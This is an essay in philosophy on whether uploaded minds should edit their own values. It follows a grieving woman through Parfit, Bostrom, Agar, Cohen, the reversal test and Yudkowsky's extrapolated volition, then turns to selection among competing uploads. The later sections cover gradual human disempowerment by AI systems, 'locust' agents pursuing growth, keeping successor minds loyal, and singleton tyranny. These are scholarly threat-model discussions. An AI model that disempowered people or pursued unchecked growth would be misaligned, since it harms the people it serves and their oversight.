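In middle age, the husband asks his wife to revoke the document. Ordinarily, someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. But the wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the middle-aged man cannot release her from it. Parfit thought this view was understandable.

The arrangement protects good and bad values equally well. A young aristocrat who despised the peasants could use the same document to stop his older self from helping them. The young socialist may also be ignorant, since he does not yet know what it is like to have children who expect to inherit. His older self knows this but has more to lose by being generous.

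The young man's best reason for binding himself is that he expects comfort to wear down his ideals, which it would do whether or not they were mistaken. If he learned that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year, he would have a reason to change his plan that his younger self could recognise. Similarly, the woman should take a change in her opinion of her grief more seriously if it comes from something she learned than if it comes directly from an edit.

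### Values that people may already have

In "Transhumanist Values" (2005), Bostrom thought that people's present values might favour lives they cannot yet appreciate. He relied on David Lewis's theory that your values are the things you would want to want if you knew them perfectly and had thought about them as clearly as you could. Lewis called such theories dispositional because they define value by how people are disposed to respond in certain conditions.

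The phrase "want to want" excludes mere cravings. An addict wants a drug but may wish he did not, and if so, the drug is not a value for him. The rest of the definition allows people to have values they have never noticed. Music could be a value for someone who had never heard any, if hearing it would make her want to love it.

Bostrom relied on the view that people value whatever they would want to want if they knew it well. By that standard, they may already value some posthuman states of mind, even though they cannot get to know those states well with the minds they have. If so, people who explore such states are pursuing their own values and need not adopt anyone else's.

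The argument shows only that such values may exist, and it becomes less clear when getting acquainted with something changes the person. The woman could listen to new music and then decide, by much the same standards as before, whether it was worth hearing. To become perfectly acquainted with life without grief, she might have to lose her grief, and her changed mind would then give the answer. Lewis wrote of imaginative acquaintance, which would let her keep her present standards while she considered the alternative, but if Paul is right, she cannot imagine life without grief well enough to do this.

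Bostrom recommended exploring carefully in small steps, because people may not know which parts of themselves they would give up until they understand the choice better. This would suit the woman if an early step let her try the unfamiliar state while keeping the standards she wanted to judge it by.

### Agar and human standards

The philosopher Nicholas Agar doubts that posthuman lives would be good by human standards. He argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that some experiences and ways of living are properly valuable for one species but may have no value for another. A human could then be right to regard becoming posthuman as a loss, even if posthumans were equally right to prize their lives.

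Agar can accept that the human would survive the change. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* explains that he separates the metaphysical question of identity from the question of what makes a person's continued existence meaningful or valuable. So the woman might exist for a million years after losing everything that made her want to continue living.

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013), Agar defined radical enhancement as improving significant abilities to levels that greatly exceed what is now possible for human beings, and moderate enhancement as improving them to levels within or close to what is now possible. A drug that gave the woman the memory of the best living mnemonist would be a moderate enhancement, while one that let her recall everything she had ever seen would be radical. Agar supports much moderate enhancement.

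Agar's case against radical enhancement depends on the difference between using an ability to get something and valuing the use of the ability itself. If someone needs to deliver a message 42 kilometres away, faster is always better. But people who watch a marathon care about the runners partly because they can imagine the effort. A posthuman who covered the distance in three minutes would be excellent at delivering messages but much less interesting to watch as an athlete. Agar also warned that a radical change may be psychologically impossible to reverse, because someone might have good reason by her old standards to refuse it and, once changed, good reason by her new standards to refuse to go back.

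Agar's line moves if "now possible" means possible for whoever is alive at the time. Suppose each generation improves its memory by 10 per cent. No generation makes a radical change, but the 25th has nearly 11 times the original capacity (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8). He could fix the line at present human abilities, but people in the 24th generation, whose standards had changed, would then need a reason to care about ours.

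Bostrom's argument also applies to human standards. Some human values, such as the wish to understand the universe, do not seem limited to what humans can achieve. Others, such as enjoying a close game with an old friend, depend on both players having similar limits. Agar and Bostrom can each be partly right about how radical enhancement would affect the life of someone who holds both kinds of values.

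### Cohen on keeping what is valuable

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, gave two main reasons for his bias towards keeping valuable things instead of exchanging them for better ones. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, beyond the amount of value in it, and they can value it because of its special relation to them. He added a third idea, that people should accept some things as given and not try to control everything.

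Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the first reason with Michelangelo's *David*. In their example, he made it from a unique material and could later have destroyed it to reuse the material for a more beautiful statue of Eve. Cohen's view implies that Michelangelo should leave *David* alone. A wedding dress illustrates the second reason. Its owner may know that it is ordinary and still refuse to exchange it for a finer one, because it is the dress she got married in.

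Cohen applied his view to human nature. He found something ghastly in the thought of a man gradually replacing his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. He also considered a genetic change that would eliminate envy, and said he would not want to remove all of humanity's bad features. He suspected this was partly because they are among the features that make humans the particular creatures people cherish. Cohen allowed that a large enough gain could justify replacing something, but thought people who made the exchange should still regret what they had lost.

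The woman can therefore accept that a mind without grief would be happier and still have a reason to keep her grief. She can say it is valuable because it is for her own father, as the dress is valuable to the bride.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, instead bases the reason on people's attachments and the pain of breaking them. This works well for anyone who cannot edit her own mind, but an upload could remove the attachment first and feel no pain. If pain were the whole reason, that edit would remove the reason too. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge actions by their consequences can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. On this view, the grief is worth more than its replacement because of where it came from.

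Pugh and colleagues also think that history explains much of the appeal of Cohen's examples. If Michelangelo had finished *Eve* in the morning and wanted to turn her into something better that afternoon, few people would object. They conclude that Cohen's view does not support a general objection to enhancement, although it may limit which methods are acceptable. It could even favour enhancements that preserve valuable human features. Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, goes further, arguing that enhancing people may be essential to maintaining present values as technology changes the world.

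*Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) considers a related case for resisting radical departures from human nature because that nature is ours. People may favour their own families without claiming that they are better than other families. But a mother who favours her daughter usually wants her to learn and grow, so partiality supports protecting humans from replacement more clearly than it supports stopping them from improving.

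### The objection from dignity

Some opponents of enhancement think it would degrade the people who chose it. The bioethicist Leon Kass wrote that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and that trying to make him more than a man might be too. He predicted that people who mastered their own nature would lose their longings and taste, and that each would become "a contented cow". The political theorist Francis Fukuyama feared that enhancement would undermine equality. He thought human dignity depends on an essential quality he called Factor X, which gives every member of the species a higher moral status than the rest of nature.

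*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) distinguishes two meanings of "dignity": a moral status, especially an inalienable right to a basic level of respect, and a kind of excellence or nobility, which people have in very different degrees. Bostrom argued that posthumans could have both. Societies have extended full moral status to women and to men without property, and nobody else had to lose theirs. Posthumans might also be nobler than any human.

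Kass used Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a warning. Bostrom answered that Huxley's characters are not posthuman, because their rulers have deliberately stunted their intelligence and independence. He added that we might already seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, and that reading, cities and long lives have not degraded us.

His answer to Fukuyama is convincing about status. A right to respect protects the woman from other people whether or not she can grieve. But she can't use that right to decide whether she should remove her grief, since she would still have it after a bad change.

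Dignity as excellence bears on her choice, but it needs a standard of excellence. The most serious part of Kass's fear is that changing a mind can also change that standard. A cow's approval of its own contentment doesn't show that contentment is enough. Bostrom accepted that some people might turn themselves into degraded posthumans, and thought society should respond with education and persuasion instead of a ban. That is a reasonable policy for governments, but the woman still has to decide which changes would degrade her.

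### The reversal test

People may also overvalue the minds they have because they are used to them. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose the service they had and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose the service they had and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one.

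Their test looks for the same bias in judgements about changing people. The woman could apply it to her memory as follows:

1. She picks something that varies by degrees. Suppose she forgets half the details of an ordinary day within a week.
2. A proposed modification would extend this to two weeks. She thinks it would be bad for her, because she would brood over every insult.
3. She considers a change in the other direction, so that she would forget half the details in three and a half days. She thinks this would be bad too.
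4. She is now claiming that her present rate of forgetting is better than slightly faster or slower rates. Few points on a scale have this property, so she owes an explanation of why hers does.
5. If she cannot find one, she has reason to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord consider several explanations she might give. Evolution might have found the best rate, but it would have done so for people who lived in small bands and had different things to remember. Making the change could be disruptive, but the disruption would happen once and the benefits would last. The change could be risky, but its unexpected effects could be good as well as bad. Finally, she might fear becoming someone else, though this is a weak objection to a small change.

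They also offer a stronger version, the double reversal test. Suppose a chemical gets into the water and makes everyone forget faster. Doctors develop a permanent treatment that restores memory to its usual level, and people gladly accept it. Years later the chemical disappears. If people do nothing, their memories will be better than before the accident. Hardly anyone would put the chemical back to prevent this. If the improvement is welcome then, there is a strong case for accepting the same treatment when no chemical ever entered the water.

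The double reversal test can give a different result for grief. Suppose an infection makes everyone's grief unbearably strong, and a permanent treatment returns it to normal. When the infection dies out, people will grieve less than they did before it. Some may then want to reverse the treatment so that they can mourn a parent or friend properly. For them, the test provides no argument for weakening grief.

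The test also cannot easily settle whether to remove grief altogether. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it is less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best point. The test is therefore more useful against people who reject every small improvement than against Agar, who objects mainly to large ones.

### Where the test does not answer Cohen

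The reversal test requires people to explain why the present state is better than the alternatives on either side of it. Cohen's conservative prefers to keep what exists without claiming that it is better, and he may even agree that a replacement would be more valuable.

Nebel argues that some conservative preferences pass the test, because a person has a reason to oppose changes in both directions if both would damage something valuable that already exists. He compares this with the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more. Job would have refused to exchange his first children for slightly better or slightly worse ones, and he would not have needed to prove that they were the best possible children.

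Cohen thought that Bostrom and Ord's test did not apply to his view, because they discuss the value of consequences while he was describing how people should treat valuable things. Nebel replies that an outcome may be better partly because people in it treat valuable things properly. In a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that includes Cohen's essay, Ralf Bader similarly suggested reading conservatism as a view about value. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) avoids the dispute by proposing that certain properties of a thing, rather than its being the status quo, directly justify conserving it.

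However, a conservative must still identify something valuable that the change would damage. The woman can do this more easily for her grief than for her rate of forgetting. Slower forgetting would help her keep her existing memories, so Cohen's view may favour it. Even where conservatism supports the present state, Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the reasons for change may be stronger.

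### Extrapolating what people want

In his 2004 essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky tried to find a judge who would know more than people do now and still represent them. He imagined people who "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". A superintelligence would act where their wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A does what Fred asked but doesn't get him what he wants. Fred is missing only one fact, and he would agree that box B was the better choice as soon as someone told him.

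Other cases require a larger change to the person. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. He also wanted the machine to estimate how uncertain its predictions were and how much a person's wishes contradicted each other. As a safeguard, he considered a human "Last Judge", who could review the expected result and veto it, but not change it.

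The method would replace the woman's two conflicting opinions with the opinion of an imagined version of herself who understood both. But that version's opinion may depend on which improvements come first. Suppose her loyalty to her father is 5 out of 10, and she will want to keep her grief if her loyalty ends up above 5. She wishes she were calmer, which would halve her loyalty, and more faithful to the dead, which would add 4 to it. If she becomes calmer first, her loyalty ends up at 5/2 + 4 = 6.5 and she keeps her grief. If she becomes more faithful first, it ends up at (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 and she removes her grief.

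Whether a changed mind is better also depends on the kind of improvement wanted. A woman mourning her father may wish at three in the morning that she no longer mourned, and on his birthday that she mourned him better. Somebody has to decide which wish describes the person she wants to be. Nebel makes a related point about theories based on what people would prefer in ideal conditions. A theorist can remove any preference by defining the ideal person as lacking whatever causes it, but this assumes that the preference is a mistake without showing that it is.

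The philosopher David Sobel raised another difficulty in 1994. Some lives, perhaps including that of someone raised in a strict Amish community, feel as they do partly because the people living them do not know the alternatives. A judge who knew every kind of life could not experience such a life as those people do. What the judge learned first might also affect how it experienced everything else.

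Yudkowsky's proposal partly answers this, because it lets people's wishes govern how the machine extrapolates them and has the machine act only where the results converge. The machine could try the improvements in many orders and use only the answers they all produced. This would easily settle the case of Fred's diamond. It might give the woman no answer about her grief, but it could at least show her that the decision depended on which kind of person she chose to become. People who disagree about how to extrapolate would still need an initial method for deciding whose wishes about methods to follow.

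### Four tests for one change

The woman can also judge the removal of her grief without consulting a superintelligence. Suppose her grief now has a strength of 100. She refuses to remove all of it but agrees to reduce it by a fifth, because she is tired and has work to do. After each reduction she gets used to the result and agrees to lose another fifth of what remains. After ten reductions the strength of her grief is about 11 (100 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 10.7). By then she sees no reason to keep the rest and removes it.

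| Test | Who judges | Verdict | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The woman with all her grief | Refuse | She has never lived without it |
| Later approval | The woman with no grief | Accept | She can hardly miss it |
| Approval at every step | Each version in turn | Accept | None has to compare the end with the beginning |
| Reversibility | Whoever controls the switch | Try it | The changed woman may never want to go back |

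Approval at every step allows a result that the original woman rejected, even though it seems more demanding than prior approval. This is partly because her standards change with each reduction, but even fixed standards might not prevent the problem. Nebel describes an argument from the philosopher Larry Temkin. A very long life with two years of terrible torture seems better than one with four years of slightly milder torture, and each further step to longer and milder pain also seems to make the life worse. Yet the last life, with only a trivial pain spread over a vast length of time, seems better than the first. If Temkin is right, a series of sound comparisons between neighbouring steps does not settle how the first and last compare.

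She could also require the original woman to approve each result. This would stop the reductions at 80, but it would also have stopped the eight-year-old boy from growing up to fall in love.

Reversibility is more useful if she decides in advance when the change will end. She could remove her grief for a month and have it return automatically. She would then judge the experiment by her old standards, with some memory of living without the grief. Before starting, she could write down what would count as an improvement, such as seeing her friends more often and still wanting to visit her father's grave. If she met the first condition but not the second, she would have learned something she could not have learned from her earlier refusal or her later contentment.

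The trial would give her imperfect knowledge. With her grief restored, she might remember what she did that month but not how it felt. A month might also be too short to show how she would treat a friend whose child had died. And once her grief was gone, she might ask to stay that way. If a friend controlled the switch, that friend would then face a choice like the one the Russian's wife faced. But the wife had to choose permanently between two versions of her husband, while the woman's friend could restore the grief, ask her again, and let her remove it if she still wanted to.

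## Whether chosen values would last under competition

Suppose the woman decides to keep her grief and never regrets it. Minds like hers could still become rare. If uploads compete for computing power, those who spend time mourning their fathers may lose ground to those who don't.

### How selection would work

The objection runs as follows:

1. Uploads can copy themselves and edit the copies, so the population soon contains many kinds of mind.
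2. Some kinds gain money, energy and computing power faster than others.
3. Copies inherit the habits of the minds they came from, including how they spend what they earn.
4. Minds that gain resources faster can afford to run more copies.
5. Therefore, any trait that uses up resources without helping to gain them becomes rarer.

Leisure is the most obvious trait of this kind, but reliving old memories and feeling grief also take computing time. Suppose everyone's wealth brings in an income of 10 per cent a year. One group reinvests all of it and grows at 10 per cent. The woman's group spends a tenth of its income on remembering, mourning and swimming, so it grows at 9 per cent. If each group starts with half of all wealth, the share that belongs to the woman's group after *t* years is

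1 / (1 + e^(0.01t)).

It falls to about 27 per cent after a century and to less than 1 per cent after 500 years.

How long this takes depends on the gap between the growth rates. If the gap were a thousandth as large, the fall to 27 per cent would take 100,000 years. But uploads might grow much faster than any human economy, since their numbers could double in days. If both groups earned 10 per cent a day instead of 10 per cent a year, the woman's group would fall to 27 per cent in a little over three months.

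Nobody in this example changes her values. Mourners can become a tiny minority even if every one of them still endorses her grief, so the woman cannot prevent that outcome just by choosing carefully which edits to accept.

### A rich world with nobody in it

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways selection could remove everything people care about while civilisation grew richer and more complex.

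In the first, uploads learn to separate their mental abilities into modules and trade them. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do her accounts, later a language module, and then an "executive" module that reads her goals and runs her life. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, fall behind. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only modules working together in arrangements that feel nothing. Bostrom compared such arrangements with companies and states, which most people value only because they serve conscious beings. He called the result, in a sense, an uninhabited society.

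In the second, the workers are still conscious, but they do only dull, intense work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, friendship and games disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom did not predict whether human-like minds would survive competition. They might be efficient, for instance if a mathematics module works well only with the language module it developed alongside. He questioned the belief that evolution can be trusted because it has already produced consciousness and reason. Even if life died out before producing intelligent observers on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, observers on the rest would look back on an unbroken record of success.

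He also explained why present comfort is weak evidence of future comfort. Income per person has risen for two centuries because economies have grown faster than populations. Populations have grown slowly because people take years to mature and often want few children. Neither limit applies to uploads. If the economy doubled every year and the number of uploads doubled every month, average income after one year would be 2/2¹², or about one two-thousandth, of what it was.

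Bostrom doubted that play would survive as a way to show off ability, as a peacock's tail does. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates to reproduce. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also give more reliable information about it than a witty conversation. Some displays are not worth saving anyway, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs of the Pacific Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

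### Hanson on descendants who disagree with us

In "If Uploads Come First", a 1994 article for the extropians' journal, Hanson argued that easy copying of uploaded minds would push wages down towards the cost of running one. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of such minds, most of them copied from a small number of unusually productive people. The copies work for most of their waking hours. Hanson thought their lives could still be worth living, and he warned readers against judging them too quickly, since our ancestors would have found much of our own way of life disturbing.

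On this view, changes in values are a normal part of history. A medieval farmer might be appalled that his descendants had abandoned his religion and chosen their own spouses, but few people now wish he had been able to stop them. Hanson applies the same reasoning to artificial minds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Hanson's complaint that people who worry about AI treat it as alien and want too much control over the values that will steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of the complaint implausible but thinks Hanson has identified something that should make the people it criticizes uncomfortable.

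The comparison with ancestors is strongest for descendants who disagree with us but can still feel. The farmer would recognise that people today love their children and mourn their parents, because human brains have changed very little since his time. Uploads could edit even the parts of the mind that have stayed the same. History therefore gives people some reason to tolerate descendants with unfamiliar beliefs about marriage or religion, but it contains no example of descendants who feel nothing.

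### Competing first and enjoying life later

The growth example assumes that the woman's group spends part of its income every year. It could instead reinvest everything, as its rivals do, and spend the proceeds later.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, examined this reply. It rests on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds roughly that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can do whatever their competitors do. For example, a mind that wants happiness and a mind that wants paperclips both need energy and computers first, so they can behave identically until they have enough to pursue their different goals.

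The reply works well for stored memories, which take up so little space that deleting the woman's memory of the lake would hardly make her faster. Using the memory takes more resources than storing it, but she could put that off.

But if the competition never ends, it may never be safe for her to act on her values. She could spend ten thousand years doing nothing but work, with her father's memory in storage and her grief switched off. Bostrom noted that some agents might survive a struggle only by permanently suppressing such inclinations. She would still have her values in the sense that she would act on them if it were safe, but she would not be living the life she uploaded to continue.

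Her values also prevent her from using some strategies. Carlsmith gave several examples. A competitor may be willing to lie and steal. The most effective methods may cause suffering, which a good agent considers bad in itself and wants to avoid. Good agents may have to protect biological humans, who are easy to harm. They may also pause to consider whether they are making a mistake, while others press ahead.

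Finally, an agent that cares about its values has to make sure that its copies and successors share them. An agent that is happy for any successor to gain power can skip this work. The size of its advantage depends on whether the other agent loses growth once or repeatedly. Suppose both groups in the example reinvest everything, but the woman's group loses one year of growth while it works out how to check its copies. Its share falls from 50 to about 47.5 per cent and stays there. If checking instead slows its growth by one percentage point every year, its share falls to 27 per cent in a century, just as if it had spent the money on leisure.

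A very intelligent mind might need to solve the problem only once. But each new design could be as hard for its predecessor to understand as the predecessor was for its own makers. Agents would then have to solve the problem again with every major improvement, and those who didn't mind some change in their successors would have the advantage.

### What agreement can and cannot stop

Competitors can sometimes agree to stop a race that harms them all. Two countries that fear each other may both build huge arsenals, though both would rather have small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. Civilisations racing to settle the galaxy might likewise burn most of its resources as fuel. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because every party wants an agreement and better technology may make promises easier to verify.

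He is more worried about agents that want growth for its own sake, which he calls "locusts". Someone who wants to build anything in a new galaxy, even paperclips, has a reason to preserve its resources, but a locust will burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. It also has no interest in an agreement to slow down.

When a member of the audience questioned this, Carlsmith admitted that he had made the problem harder by choosing the worst competitor from all possible minds. Competition might never produce a true locust. But he thought it could still push agents in that direction, because those who come to love something useful, such as growth, for its own sake may gain a small advantage over those who want it only as a means.

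The damage also depends on how easily settlers can defend what they hold. A reader of the forum version of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at perhaps 80 per cent, and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked might lose only about 20 per cent of the value of the future. Attackers would have to send forces across enormous distances, while the first arrivals could protect themselves with a small part of their resources. The reader acknowledged a serious counterargument, that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets. These are guesses about technology that nobody has built, so the 20 per cent figure mainly shows how much the expected loss depends on whether defence is easier than attack.

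Bostrom thought that only a singleton could reliably control selection. By this he meant a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government, a superintelligence, an alliance or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcing itself. A singleton would have no rivals, but if one country among several protected leisure and the others did not, selection would act between countries, and the protective country would lose influence or give up its policy.

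### Living on a surplus

A group can grow richer even as its share of all wealth falls. After a century, the woman's group in the growth example owns only 27 per cent of all wealth, but that is about 8,000 times what it started with (e⁹ ≈ 8,100). This is more than enough if all she wants is to go on remembering her father.

Bostrom distinguished these two ways of being outcompeted. Agents who enjoy life may die out, or they may survive indefinitely while owning an ever smaller fraction of the world. He thought the second outcome would still be a disaster, because the resources that other agents took could have supported good lives. It would be a disaster for anyone who wants the whole future to be as good as possible, but the woman hopes only to keep her own life, and a small share could be enough for that.

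But she could satisfy it only if she remained an owner. An upload who lives on wages has no surplus once cheaper copies can do her job. An owner depends on others to respect her property, which may be hard to ensure if they have become far more powerful. Bostrom pointed out that they could rob her openly or persuade a government to change the law in their favour.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar could happen to present-day humans without a sudden takeover by machines. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and governments have needed citizens to pay taxes and fight in wars. If AI systems took over these roles, institutions could neglect people without harming themselves. Companies could also use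 their growing wealth to influence laws and opinions that might otherwise protect human workers.

They make the same argument about culture. Harmful ideas have always needed humans to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. An idea that machines could spread among themselves would not have this limit.

Kulveit and colleagues separate relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while the cultures have little power in modern states. Absolute disempowerment could follow if machines bid up the price of land and energy, because a surplus that had seemed ample would then buy less each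 year.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume that technical progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because people who are losing their jobs and influence may strike, vote or riot before they have lost everything. But they would have to act while institutions still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect growing prosperity to hide their loss of power at first.

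### Whether competition might favour good minds

Competition produced human beings, so it can produce creatures who love, play and mourn. Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk (*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*) that competition among artificial minds might produce such creatures again.

He begins with plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no one perfect kind has replaced all the others. When a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it and its advantage shrinks, so competition can maintain variety.

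Millidge then argues that human kindness evolved because groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who do not. Affection helps people find allies, and anger makes them punish cheats. He expects similar traits where many agents have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved and can gain from trade. A single dominant mind would meet none of these conditions, since nobody could punish it.

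Several readers replied that useful cooperation is not friendship. If a friend visits the woman every week because it helps his career, and stops as soon as it no longer does, she loses something, but she never had the friendship she thought she had. One reader added that companies also have reputations and keep agreements, and that a world containing only companies would be dead. Another pointed out that cooperation among humans of similar power has done little for other animals.

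Millidge's own conditions strengthen this objection. He thinks people follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot calculate, each time, whether stealing would benefit them. A much more intelligent mind might make that calculation, and it could cooperate as often as a human does without caring about anyone. Evolution gave people feelings that persist when they are inconvenient, but the minds that Vinge called strongly superhuman might need nothing like them.

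Carlsmith considers the more hopeful possibility that any sufficiently intelligent agent that models itself is conscious, in which case even a world of locusts would contain a great deal of experience. Nobody knows whether this is true, and even if it is, the experience might not be pleasant or include anything like the afternoon at the lake.

### Stopping drift without freezing values

One way to try to protect present values is to forbid new kinds of mind. Uploads could prevent accidental changes by checking every copy against the original before running it, but new traits can also emerge when people learn, grow or add abilities. Bostrom thought that preventing all such traits might require a "fossilized world" in which nobody could experiment on themselves or reorganise society. Even this would fail if some of the original population already wanted to make as many copies of themselves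 as possible.

A government strong enough to keep values from drifting could also preserve its mistakes, as Roman slaveholders might have preserved slavery with the help of a superintelligence. Bostrom accepted that a singleton, a single decision-making power over the whole world, might become a permanent tyranny. Carlsmith compared the rulers of such a world to the mythical Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

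It is difficult to let people change their values for good reasons while preventing changes that happen only because some minds grow faster. One test is whether a change would still have happened if it had brought no competitive advantage. For example, reflection may explain why uploads gave up mourning if they did so after long discussion and would have done so even if mourning had put them at no disadvantage, but selection explains it if they gave it up because mourners kept going bankrupt.

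Bostrom's preferred policy was to tax the kinds of outsourcing that threaten conscious minds and subsidise the minds that enjoy life. In the growth example, a government could take 0.5 per cent of the faster group's wealth each year and give it to the slower group. Both would then grow at 9.5 per cent, and their shares would stay equal. Anyone could still stop mourning, but doing so would no longer increase their share of the wealth. The subsidy would also help if a million people each wanted conscious life to continue but left the others to pay for it, a problem that generosity alone might not solve.

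Officials would still have to decide which minds qualify, so the policy builds in some of today's opinions about what is valuable, though it leaves more room for change than a ban does. Some minds might also fake grief to collect the money.

A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested forbidding only locusts and leaving everyone else alone. This would lock in very little. Another questioner suspected that the danger came from many minds that each cared slightly too much about growth, in which case the ban might achieve little.

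Bostrom also mentioned "safety pacts" for individuals, in which people authorise trusted agents, or copies of themselves, to reverse any change they would not have approved beforehand. The woman's friend with the switch is a simple version of this. Such a pact could keep her values from drifting, but it would do nothing about strangers without one who were multiplying faster than she was.

Christiano proposed in 2021 that people try to separate deliberation from competition. Ideally everyone would stop competing until they had worked out what they wanted, but he thought this would be hard to arrange. Instead, machines might compete on people's behalf while the people thought, shielded from manipulation. This would give the woman time to reconsider her grief without losing ground. The machines would have to stay loyal throughout the competition, so the plan works only if keeping successors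 loyal puts them at little disadvantage.

Protection from selection would not guarantee that values improved. Millidge argues that creatures with plenty of slack, meaning room to survive without being efficient, tend to drift at random, and that most random changes are for the worse. Hanson has similarly argued since 2024 that modern cultures have become so few, large and rich that selection no longer removes their harmful habits. A reader of Millidge's talk replied that neither slack nor competition reliably produces goodness. If that is right, a society that had ended competition would still need people who argued about its values and were free to act on their conclusions.
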